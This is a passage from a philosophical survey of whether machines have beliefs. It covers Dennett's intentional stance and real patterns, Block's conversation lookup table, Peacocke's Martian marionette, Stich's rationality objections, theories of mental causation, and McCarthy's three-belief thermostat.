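|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 70 | 170 |
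| 90 | 100 | 420 | 520 |
| 450 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If 90 of the 900 dots are wrong, the rule plus a list of exceptions is still much shorter than a list of every dot's colour. If half are wrong, stating the rule doesn't make the description any shorter. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

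People can fail to notice a pattern that is there. If we rewrote the same dots as a string of letters and digits, most of us would see no order in it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, suggests that people learn about their surroundings by extracting patterns of this kind from sensory input.

We can also leave out the exceptions. The rule then takes only 100 bits and gets 90 dots wrong, which may be acceptable if we need a quick answer. Dennett thinks we make the same kind of trade-off when we predict people from their beliefs and desires.

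He links dots to beliefs through the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to a single rule about their neighbours. In principle, somebody could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. Anyone could then predict the grid exactly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. But someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could usually predict its next move by working out a good one.

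We can now explain what is wrong with ascribing a belief and a desire to the lectern without mentioning how clever the observer is. "It stays where it is" describes everything the lectern does. Adding a belief and a desire makes the description longer without letting us predict anything more. Ascribing a belief and a desire to the stockbroker, however, replaces the Martians' enormous description of particles, which is like the list of 900 colours.

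Getting from the physical system to the pattern is still a problem, because with a complicated enough scheme of interpretation, one could read a game of chess into almost any flickering grid. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism and proposes a stricter test, under which a system really has a pattern only if a short program could do the interpreting.

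### Pure instrumentalism, mild realism and strong realism

Discussions of Dennett often run together three positions, which differ over what we commit ourselves to when we ascribe a belief:

| | What an ascription of belief is | What follows if two interpretations predict equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Pure instrumentalism | A tool for prediction, and nothing more | We may use whichever is more convenient |
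| Mild realism | A description of an objective pattern in behaviour | Both patterns may be real, with no further fact about which interpretation is right |
| Strong realism | A claim about inner states that have content and cause behaviour | One may still be right and the other wrong, depending on what is inside |

Readers had good reason to take Dennett for a pure instrumentalist. In 1971, he wrote that his definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that we can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing these states to them. He added that calling the states "Intentional whatnots" would not change the predictions, and that the decision to take the stance was pragmatic.

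Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, calls Dennett "a self-professed instrumentalist" and quotes a passage that treats beliefs as "idealized fictions" for predicting and explaining action. Stich also retells Dennett's story of two robots, Ruth and Sally, both built to act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's inner processes closely match Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a different method. The same beliefs and desires predict what all three will do, so ascribing those beliefs and desires does not commit us to anything about how any of the three works inside.

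Other critics have also read Dennett as an instrumentalist. Lycan's 1988 commentary is titled *Dennett's instrumentalism*. Lynne Rudder Baker (1989) argues in *Instrumental Intentionality* that Dennett cannot combine instrumentalism about belief with a thoroughly physical view of the world, because his official theory conflicts with how he uses its key concepts.

Dennett's position was clearer by 1981. He had defined an intentional system in *Intentional Systems* but set aside whether such a system really has beliefs. In *True Believers*, he argued that being an intentional system is all there is to having beliefs. He also conceded there that his way of presenting the view had sometimes suggested that belief depends on the observer, an idea he wanted to discourage. He held that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. A pure instrumentalist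 would have no reason to insist on this, or to argue that the Martians are missing anything.

Dennett's favourite comparison, between beliefs and centres of gravity, can be read in a realist or an instrumentalist way. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point where there may be no matter, but physicists rely on it to make accurate predictions. According to Dennett, Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, while Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. At the end of *Real Patterns*, Dennett declines to say whether his view is a sort of instrumentalism or a sort of realism, because he thinks the view is clearer than either label.

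Dennett's realism is mild because he accepts that two interpretations can conflict without either being wrong. Suppose Brown and Jones have each predicted Ella's behaviour for years and been right nine times out of ten. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they dismiss different parts of her behaviour as noise, so they make mistakes on different occasions. Brown may even be right, and Jones wrong, about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself. Jones can put this failure down to noise, just as Brown does when he is wrong about what she will order at dinner. If neither can improve his interpretation by studying his failures, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

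Davidson also accepts that different interpretations may be equally good, but he compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this makes the disagreement look too trivial. Brown and Jones expect different things of Ella, whereas switching between the two scales never changes what weather anyone expects.

A strong realist will say that Ella either intended to kill herself or did not, and that something inside her determines which. Dennett grants that a detailed examination of her brain might have shown what she was about to do, but says relying on it means giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. This explains why Brown and Jones could not have used the evidence. But the evidence could still be relevant to what Ella intended, and a strong realist would say it is exactly the evidence we need.

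Fodor's realism is stronger still, since it requires the pattern in people's behaviour to come from a matching pattern of symbols in the brain. In 1981, Dennett thought some version of this would probably turn out to be true. He reasoned that a brain of limited size produces an almost limitless range of behaviour, and that language was the only known system of representation that could do anything similar. But he regarded the symbols as a separate empirical hypothesis, and held that the pattern in behaviour would be just as real without them.

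A pattern can be real even if the process that produced it never contained a clean version of it. Dennett illustrates this with two ways of making black and white bars. One program prints clean bars and then adds random errors. Another scatters dots so that black shades gradually into white, and then sharpens the contrast until edges appear. The results look much the same, but only the first process ever contained clean bars. Dennett suspects that language sharpens our beliefs and desires in a similar way. If you order baked beans and the waiter asks how many, you may have to name a number, although your desire was never that exact. Putting beliefs and desires into words can thus make them seem more like sentences in the head than they are.

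Mild realism gives Dennett a way to explain how an ascribed belief could also be a cause, as the standard theory of action requires. Suppose a restaurant puts up a "Free Lunch" sign. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passersby can read it. Changing the lettering will make much less difference than changing what people understand the sign to mean. For Dennett, finding a pattern we can use to work out what to change to get a different result is finding a cause. A strong realist can accept that the sign's meaning matters and still ask which state inside each person caused that person to come in.

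### Taking the stance and deserving it

On Dennett's account, whether something warrants the intentional stance depends on how well the stance predicts what the thing does, not on whether people take that stance towards it.

Whether people take the intentional stance towards something often doesn't match whether the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and voluminously. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. This helped explain how to protect a water pump, but the stance yields only a few predictions of this sort about lightning. Conversely, a chess player who refuses to take the intentional stance towards a computer will keep losing to it, and its moves will remain predictable from that stance.

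Most experiments on robots and the intentional stance have studied people's tendency to take it. Datteri considers the InStance test, which Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019, the most advanced questionnaire for measuring this tendency. It consists of 34 fictional scenarios involving a humanoid robot called iCub, each with three photographs. In one scenario, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent looks away. Participants move a slider between two descriptions, "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". The researchers score each answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more mentalistic answers, and average the scores.

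A high average shows that a participant prefers to describe iCub in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. But Datteri argues that the test covers only half of the intentional stance, because it does not measure whether participants expect iCub to act rationally.

People can ascribe beliefs and desires to a machine without expecting it to act rationally. Suppose two people watch a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery is low. Both think it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever makes most sense. The second thinks it follows a fixed rule: when it wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the station is. Both expect it to head for the kitchen. If somebody blocks the kitchen door, the first may expect it to look for another way in, while the second may expect it to keep pushing at the door. They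 could still get the same score on a questionnaire like InStance.

A low score is also hard to interpret. In another scenario, iCub hands a ball to a girl who has pointed at it, and the supposedly non-mentalistic description is "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri objects that tracking something seems to involve an inner representation of where it is. Participants who choose this description may therefore still be ascribing states with content to the robot.

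The slider also does not separate people who believe that iCub wanted to cheat from people who find this a convenient way to talk. Someone can accept that a robot has desires without believing it, just as they can accept a premise for the sake of argument. Datteri thinks the difference seldom matters for research that uses the test. It would matter a great deal in a study of whether the public thinks robots have minds, though such a study would not settle whether they do. The scenarios cannot show whether iCub deserves the intentional stance either, since they are fictional and do not test any prediction about the robot.

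Other experiments try to get participants to take the stance and then measure its effects. Wiese and colleagues (2012) found that people's attention followed a face's gaze more strongly when they had been led to see the face as belonging to an agent with a mind. Chaminade and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains as they played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a robot that supposedly had a strategy, and a random number generator. Some areas responded only to the human. Datteri finds these results interesting but points out that showing someone a robot's face, or telling them that it has a strategy, does not establish what they think is going on inside it.

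He suggests that a better model is an experiment on one-year-olds by Gergely and colleagues (1995), which directly tests expectations of rational behaviour. One group of infants repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle. Another group saw the ball take the same path when nothing was in its way. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed the ball moving along either a straight path or the familiar curved one. Infants who had seen the ball go around the obstacle were more surprised by the curved path than by the straight one, although they had seen only the curved path before. They apparently expected the ball to take the shortest route available. Their surprise is good evidence that infants take the intentional stance, but the experimenters, not the ball, chose the route.

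## Whether predictive success is enough for belief and action

The infants who watched the ball could predict its path by treating it as wanting to get past the obstacle, though it wanted nothing. Dennett can reply that a ball on one short journey is not "voluminously" predictable enough to count as a believer. His critics therefore imagined systems that would behave like a person in every situation, although nothing inside them seems to think.

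### Block's conversation machine

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed asking whether a machine can pass for a human in a typed conversation instead of asking whether it can think. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block examines a refined version of this idea, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He uses "intelligence" to mean having any thought or reason at all, not cleverness.

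Older counterexamples to behaviourism did not obviously refute this definition of intelligence. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it. Block's machine is meant to be an example of something unintelligent that behaves just as if it were intelligent.

Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers goes through them all and records those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. All the machine does is search these records and print replies from them. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations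 that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Block would still call the machine unintelligent even if no one had written its replies and it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because all it does is match strings of words.

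The store of replies grows very fast. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he admits is arbitrary. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. The programmers can save space by recording only one reply to each remark, so that only the judge's choices multiply:

| Remarks the judge has made | Replies the machine needs for that point in the conversation |
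|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 10⁷⁵ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if the machine could store each reply in a single atom, it would run out of atoms at the judge's sixth remark.

More generous rules make this much worse. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom, so the table would be too big for the universe at the first remark. Over fifty exchanges, it would need about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but 367 times 50 is 18,350.)

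### Peacocke's Martian puppet

*Interpretivism*, by Byrne, discusses Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example of a human body that has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite number of conditionals, each specifying what a typical human with a certain history would do in response to certain stimulation. The body would therefore behave just like a person, but Peacocke holds that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

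The Martian setting makes the example more vivid but may mislead. If living Martians decided on each movement, it would be natural to say that the beliefs were theirs and that the body worked like a telephone. In Peacocke's version, a computer decides the movements. Byrne suggests shrinking this computer and putting it inside the body's skull, which should make no difference to whether the body has beliefs. The result is something like Block's machine with arms and legs, and Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict on it debatable.

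Dennett once conceded that we would have to revise our beliefs about some "people" if we discovered that they were organic puppets under Martian control. Stich replies that Dennett's theory gives him no reason to say this, because the puppets' behaviour would be just as predictable from the intentional stance and they would therefore still count as believers. Stich concludes that the concept of belief that matters for responsibility is not an instrumentalist one.

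### What the replies concede to realism

An obvious reply is that nobody could build such systems. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett's thesis is vulnerable to the same answer, because a single conceivable exception would refute the claim that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable in a certain way.

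Someone who thinks predictive success is enough for belief could retreat to the weaker claim that, in the actual universe, anything that behaves like a believer is one. This may well be true, and the natural explanation is that only certain kinds of inner process can produce such behaviour in the space and time available. Block argues that we should then identify intelligence with the inner structure rather than the behaviour. A realist can accept the weaker claim, because it treats predictive success as a reliable sign of belief and not as what belief consists in.

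A better reply explains why, in practice, rich behaviour requires rich inner structure. In an example from McDermott, the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks for the name. A table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given. An ordinary program can store the name in one location and consult it whenever the name matters. This location is at least a candidate for a representation, since its contents can be wrong and can affect many different replies.

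Dennett welcomes this connection, but holds that we can ascribe beliefs to a system before finding representations in it. We first discover that the intentional stance predicts the system's behavior, then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. A realist can accept this as a description of how we investigate, but still disagree with Dennett about whether those states make the system a believer or only enable it to behave like one.

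Rich inner structure may also be of the wrong kind. Block imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body and uses the results to control a robot. It needs no giant table, since it solves the same equations over and over, but he thinks it would only be computing trajectories, not thinking your thoughts. He admits that he has not fully argued for this. Many would reply that an accurate simulation reproduces the organisation of your brain and that this organisation is what matters, but this reply also appeals to what happens inside the machine.

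McDermott defends the giant table itself. Because any computer passes through a finite number of states in an hour, we could in principle take a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind and automatically convert it into a table that gave the same replies, without anybody having to compose them. McDermott argues that if the original program had beliefs, we could not rule out that the table had them too. Block could object that the conversion removes the thinking, because the table no longer works anything out. Either way, McDermott defends the table by relating its structure to that of a mind, so he treats its inside as relevant.

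Dennett has also accepted a modest condition on a system's internal processing. Responding to an early version of Block's argument at a conference in 1978, he proposed that sensible replies show intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed. Block regards this as conceding the argument, since the condition concerns how the system produces its replies. He also doubts that the condition works, because some version of his machine might get through a short conversation if postponing the explosion is enough, while requiring a system to avoid it altogether might exclude people.

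Byrne suggests a more flexible condition. Suppose a subject's beliefs are those an ideal interpreter would ascribe. We can tell the interpreter any inner fact that would rule out belief, for example that the subject is a hollow shell controlled from Mars. The interpreter does not need to know anything else about the subject's insides.

An instrumentalist who accepts any such condition can no longer say that a system has beliefs "whatever is inside it", but can exclude giant tables and hollow shells without committing to Fodor's symbols or any other particular structure. Block, similarly, would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information quite differently. He requires only that the processing have a certain "richness", and admits that he cannot say much about what that is.

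*Behaviorism and psychologism* tries to avoid even this concession by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Questions about the news might provide the evidence, since the programmers recorded the replies in advance, but Block answers that they could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. If they did this well, it is hard to see what in the conversation could reveal that the machine lacks intelligence.

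### Beliefs that nobody ought to have

Block and Peacocke suggest that the intentional stance ascribes beliefs to systems that have none. Stich argues that it also fails to ascribe beliefs that people plainly have. The stance ascribes the beliefs a system ought to have, and nobody ought to hold contradictory beliefs or overlook what their beliefs imply. People do both all the time. Stich describes an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin. He may have miscalculated, or he may have forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither makes sense if we assume the astronaut is ideally rational.

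Desires raise the same problem. A man knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants the chocolate bar at the checkout, buys it and eats it. If we may ascribe to him only the desires he ought to have, we cannot say he wanted the chocolate.

Stich finds two responses in Dennett's writings, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, perfect rationality remains the ideal, and we have to abandon the intentional stance when people fall too far short of it. Stich replies that we in fact go on ascribing beliefs and desires to such people. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives us two cents too little in change, we assume that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat us.

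Evolution does not guarantee that creatures are nearly rational, so it cannot be used to defend the hard line. Natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive, whether or not they are true. An animal that avoids every food resembling one that made it ill may be wrong about most of those foods and still live longer than a less cautious animal.

On the soft line, we can choose from a range of imperfect stances, each with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and should use whichever predicts best. Dennett was wary of this, and compared allowing for some level of error in a theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. Elsewhere he granted that we correct our predictions by learning how people actually behave, but insisted that the ideal of rationality remains the framework.

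Stich prefers the soft line but would drop the ideal of rationality. He thinks we ascribe beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves, so we can easily ascribe beliefs to someone who makes familiar mistakes, but struggle when we cannot imagine making the mistakes ourselves. Suppose that Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He says that he saw the light and remembered the rule, but that it never occurred to him to give the order. We would look for a hidden motive before believing him.

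The soft line works well for many machines. If a chess program regularly misses one kind of trap, we can say that it wants to keep its rook but does not see the danger, and so predict its mistakes as well as its good moves. But the more we rely on details of how the program fails, the closer we come to taking the design stance. Stich's own proposal has a different problem. If a machine were very reliable but made mistakes quite unlike ours, we would have trouble saying what it believed, even if we could predict it well.

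### How an ascribed belief could cause anything

The standard theory raises a different difficulty, because it requires beliefs to cause behaviour. An instrumentalist who accepts that theory seems committed to four claims that cannot all be true:

1. When a system acts intentionally, its beliefs and desires cause its behaviour.
2. Some systems act intentionally.
3. For a system to have a belief is just for ascribing that belief to be part of the best way to predict its behaviour.
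4. A fact about how best to predict behaviour cannot cause that behaviour.

The first two claims imply that some beliefs cause behaviour, and the last two imply that none do. Behaviourists have long faced this problem. As Block explains, Gilbert Ryle held that brittleness does not cause glass to break, because to call glass brittle is just to say that it breaks easily. If beliefs are like this, then saying that the chess computer believed its rook was in danger does not identify what caused it to leave our knight alone.

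Dennett has given some support to the idea that beliefs are not causes. Stich quotes him as calling beliefs abstracta, items we use in calculation like centres of gravity, as opposed to illata, which are posited by a theory as real, interacting things. Dennett argues from an example in which Jacques commits a murder in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but their experiences and interests differ so much that they are unlikely to share a single inner state. Stich replies that their states need only be similar enough for us to describe them in the same way. Each man's state could then be a cause, even if no two were exactly alike.

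The standard theory of action, on which reasons cause actions, is hard to reconcile with a purely predictive account of belief. One could deny that reasons cause actions, as Ginet does, or reject the predictive account and become a strong realist. One could also deny that people act intentionally, but hardly anyone will. Those who want to keep both the standard theory and something like Dennett's view have to show how a belief that we identify by interpretation can also be a cause.

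Davidson needed an answer himself. Besides defending the causal theory of action, he held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a person believes. His 1970 paper "Mental Events" starts from three claims:

- Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones.
- If one event causes another, a strict law covers them under some description.
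- No strict law connects events under their mental descriptions, because we ascribe beliefs partly by asking what it would be rational to believe, and nothing in physics corresponds to this.

It follows that a mental event which causes a movement must also have a physical description, under which the strict law applies, and is therefore a physical event. If the chess computer does notice a threat to its rook, the noticing is the same event as some switching of transistors. The switching causes the computer's move, so the noticing causes it too. A belief is a standing state, not an event, but Davidson pointed out that the beginning of a state is an event and can be a cause.

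The usual objection is that a state's meaning may play no part in what the state causes. In Dretske's example, a soprano's singing shatters glass because of its pitch and amplitude, whatever the words mean. Similarly, the computer's noticing a threat to its rook may cause its move only because of the electrical properties of the noticing. Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them, and that it makes no sense to ask which description does the causing. His reply shows that the noticing is a cause, but it doesn't tell us why mentioning the threat to the rook explains the move.

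Davidson's solution poses a further problem for instrumentalists because it requires a particular inner event for each mental event that has effects, and predictive success does not guarantee that there is one. In Block's machine, a single table lookup would have to be three mental events at once: noticing a pun, recalling the judge's name and deciding to tease him.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a different solution, which they called program explanation. The usual illustration is a sealed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. One group of molecules strikes the glass hard enough to break it. The temperature ensures that some group will do this, so if those molecules had missed, others would have cracked the glass. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programs" for the cracking. It helps to explain the cracking without exerting a further force on the glass.

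A belief could program for behaviour in the same way. If the stockbroker believes that General Motors shares will rise and wants to make money, some movement of his fingers or vocal cords will place an order, whichever nerves produce the movement. This account fits Dennett's claim that the Martians miss this kind of pattern. It also gives brittleness a role, since a brittle glass has some molecular structure that will give way when somebody drops it.

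A defender of the standard theory may find program explanation too weak. On Jackson and Pettit's view, the temperature is relevant to the cracking, but only the molecules produce it. If the theory requires beliefs to produce actions, adopting program explanation changes the theory. Program explanation also doesn't exclude Block's machine, because the machine's apparent wish to tease the judge ensures that some suitable reply is in the table.

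### List's two counterfactuals

List holds that beliefs can be causes in a full sense, because he thinks of a cause as something that makes a difference. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have that mental state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that mental state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

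Suppose that a warehouse robot has to reach a loading bay. Aisle 3 is the shortest route, but a pallet has fallen across it. The robot has recorded this on its map, so it takes aisle 4. We can compare three candidates for the cause:

| Candidate cause | Without it, would the robot have taken aisle 4? | With it, would the robot take aisle 4 in similar circumstances? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact pattern of electrical charges in its memory | Yes | Yes |
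| Having power | No | Not always |
| Representing aisle 3 as blocked | No | Yes |

To make the required difference, a candidate needs a "no" in the middle column and a "yes" in the right column. The exact pattern of charges is too specific. If the robot's clock had read one second later, some charges would have been different, but the map would still have shown aisle 3 as blocked and the robot would still have gone round it. Having power is too general, because a robot with power takes aisle 3 when the map shows it as clear. Only the representation of the aisle as blocked passes both tests.

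List also explains this using control variables, which we can change to produce systematic changes in something else. We can usually influence people more effectively by giving them information than by interfering with their brains. Likewise, to send the robot down aisle 3, an engineer would correct the map instead of trying to set each charge by hand. The charges still implement the map, but List argues that implementing a cause does not by itself make something the difference-maker.

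This account allows beliefs to be causes without adding any causal influence beyond that of the electronics, but it requires us to identify the belief independently of the action it explains. If "the robot believes aisle 3 is blocked" only summarised its taking aisle 4, the first counterfactual would be trivially true, because a robot that had taken aisle 3 would have been described differently. We could equally say that a lectern would move if it stopped wanting to stay where it is. The counterfactual is not trivial if the robot shows the same belief in other ways, such as warning other robots about the pallet, or if we can find the record on its map. Dennett can rely on the robot's other behaviour, while a strong realist will want the map.

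Larry is a problem for this account. He went to the barber for a haircut and not for cream soda, but suppose he would have gone for the soda anyway. Then he would have gone even without the desire for a haircut, so this desire fails the first test, even though it was his reason. A defender can describe the action more precisely and say that without that desire, Larry would not have sat down in the barber's chair. This helps when different reasons lead to different behaviour at some point, but sometimes they may not.

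### The intentional stance as evidence of agency

List agrees with Dennett that we should test whether something is an agent by asking whether the intentional stance explains it well. But he thinks the stance's success is only evidence of agency and does not constitute it. He compares this success to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. Physicists likewise have evidence for gravity because assuming it explains so much, but nobody concludes that gravity is just the usefulness of that assumption.

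On this view, the strongest evidence comes from systems that we cannot adequately explain without the stance. A chess computer, which Dennett counts as a believer, does not meet this standard. List points out that we can describe it by a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning goals or choices. He therefore sees no need to view it as an agent that makes choices, though he notes that someone might object that we have not eliminated the computer's goal if we can state the rule only by referring to what the computer is trying to maximise.

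Nozick's Martians might never need the intentional stance. This is a problem for anyone who defines agency by that need, but not for List, who treats the need as evidence of agency. What counts as good evidence can vary with the observer's abilities while the fact it supports stays the same. List can also accept Block's verdict that the conversation machine does not think. Its replies would be strong but misleading evidence of thought, just as a driving licence is misleading evidence that its holder can drive if the holder has since gone blind.

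This brings List much closer to realism. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of such states. The success of the stance is then evidence that the system really has states of these kinds. But he offers no theory of what makes a state a representation, so he leaves open exactly what would make it true that a machine has beliefs, and the realists' disagreement about content applies to his view too.

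A worry from discussions on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, also points towards realism. A system's past predictability does not explain why it would pursue the same goal in new situations. Suppose that a robot has worked in a hundred buildings and always left by the exit, and that every exit had a green lamp above it. "It wants to reach the exit" and "it heads for green lamps" both predict everything it has done so far. If the next building has an unlit exit and a green lamp over a vending machine, the two descriptions predict different behaviour, and the robot's record does not show which prediction is right.

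Dennett can say that a pattern includes what a system would do as well as what it has done, so the robot's behaviour in the new building will help to show which pattern is real. But that helps us only afterwards, and to expect one result in advance we need reason to think the robot's past successes had a common source, as Bennett argued about animals. If an engineer found that the robot stores the exit's position and compares routes to it, we would have good reason to expect it to leave by the unlit door. The hundred correct predictions alone give us no more reason to expect that than to expect it to stop at the vending machine.

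## The thermostat and other simple machines

It is hard to say what the robot among the green lamps wants, because we do not know how it works. But everyone agrees on how a thermostat's coil, contacts and magnet work, so people who disagree about whether the thermostat believes anything must disagree about what belief is. McCarthy chose the example because it is simple and partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought that talk of machines' beliefs was just sloppy.

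### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy distinguished whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it. Such ascriptions are most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for machines whose structure we hardly know. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but of little use.

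Ascribing beliefs to a computer can be useful even to someone who has a complete listing of its program. The listing does not show what state the program is in at a given moment, and simulating the program might take a billion times too long. McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If the system won't run a user's program, perhaps it believes that he doesn't want the program run, or that he has used up his quota. Someone fixing the system can often test these ideas while knowing little about its inner workings.

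McCarthy imagined robots made of cells in the Game of Life, each of which knows the single law of its world and how that world began. Such a robot could simulate its world's history, but only more slowly than the history unfolds. If it could predict its own future in time, it could disobey the prediction. McCarthy claimed, without a proof, that even with its knowledge the robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots to compete or cooperate with them. Nozick's Martians can do without such ascriptions only because, in the story, they can calculate faster than events unfold in the world they belong to.

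To make his ascriptions exact, McCarthy used a predicate, B(*s*, *p*), which is true if the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, B works like this:

| Room temperature | What the thermostat believes | What it tells the heating to do |
|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or below | "The room is too cold" | Turn on |
| Between 19 and 21 degrees | "The room is OK" | Nothing |
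| 21 degrees or above | "The room is too hot" | Turn off |

McCarthy also ascribed one goal to the thermostat, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, its own beliefs, or even whether the heating is on. We express its beliefs in our language, but McCarthy did not suppose that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold".

Nothing so far rules out a sillier predicate, on which a thermostat at 18 degrees believes that Napoleon won at Waterloo. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one definition that would pick out the right B for every machine in every world. He proposed instead a list of criteria for judging any B that somebody suggests. Four of them matter most for the thermostat:

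- The beliefs should be as consistent as possible. The thermostat never holds two of its three beliefs at once.
- They should change in a reasonable way, for example because of something the machine observes. The thermostat's beliefs change with the temperature.
- The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The thermostat calls for heat when it believes the room is too cold.
- We should ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for what the machine does. Three are enough for the thermostat, and a stone gets none, since it neither changes nor behaves.

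The thermostat does less well on another criterion, that a machine should believe the obvious consequences of its beliefs, because it does no reasoning.

More than one belief predicate may be reasonably good for the same machine. McCarthy considered giving the thermostat two separate beliefs, one about what the temperature is and one about what it should be. He was not sure whether this version was better, but it would suit someone looking for errors in the thermometer. His rule was that a machine believes a sentence only if it does so under every reasonably good predicate. He expected few serious conflicts, and compared the task to solving a cryptogram, where people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short.

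*The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. If we only thought about sets with one member, we would not bother with the concept of number, but a number system still has to include one. Similarly, nobody needs the concept of belief for thermostats, but a theory of machines' beliefs should cover them as its simplest case. Complexity is not the criterion for inclusion, since, as McCarthy observed, cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to find beliefs or goals to ascribe to them.

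### The house that was too hot

McCarthy took a practical example from his own heating system. One thermostat controlled the flow of hot water upstairs and another the flow downstairs, while a third switched the furnace on and off to keep the water at the right temperature. When it became too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. He found that neither was mistaken, and that a controller had tried to shut off the water but failed because a valve was stuck.

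Asking about mistaken beliefs helped because it separated faults in sensing from faults in acting. If a thermostat is wrong about the temperature, it needs repair. If it is right and the house is still too hot, the fault is in the equipment it controls, and replacing the thermostat won't help. An engineer could draw the same distinction by talking about sensors and valves, so the example shows that belief-talk can be convenient, but not that it is necessary.

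Suppose someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and the furnace. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help whoever repairs it. This claim would be hard to support with a theory based only on behaviour, since the thermostat no longer affects the heating. McCarthy sounds like a realist when he assigns beliefs to a machine's inner states, but like an instrumentalist when he lets our purposes help decide which assignment is a good one.

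In the paper that introduced the Chinese room, Searle took McCarthy's thermostats as a good reason to reject this approach. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. McCarthy had already declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he ascribed mental qualities one at a time and did not claim that a thermostat had a mind.

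McCarthy's own definition of a legitimate ascription supports a stronger objection. If we hear that Jay believes the room is too cold, we expect him to put on a jumper, shut the window or complain. If we hear that the thermostat believes it, we expect only that it will call for heat. McCarthy could answer that the two cases share a core, since in each, something registers the cold and, together with a goal, leads to an attempt to warm the room. The ascription is then legitimate only if that core is most of what we mean by belief.

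### What a thermostat's beliefs are about

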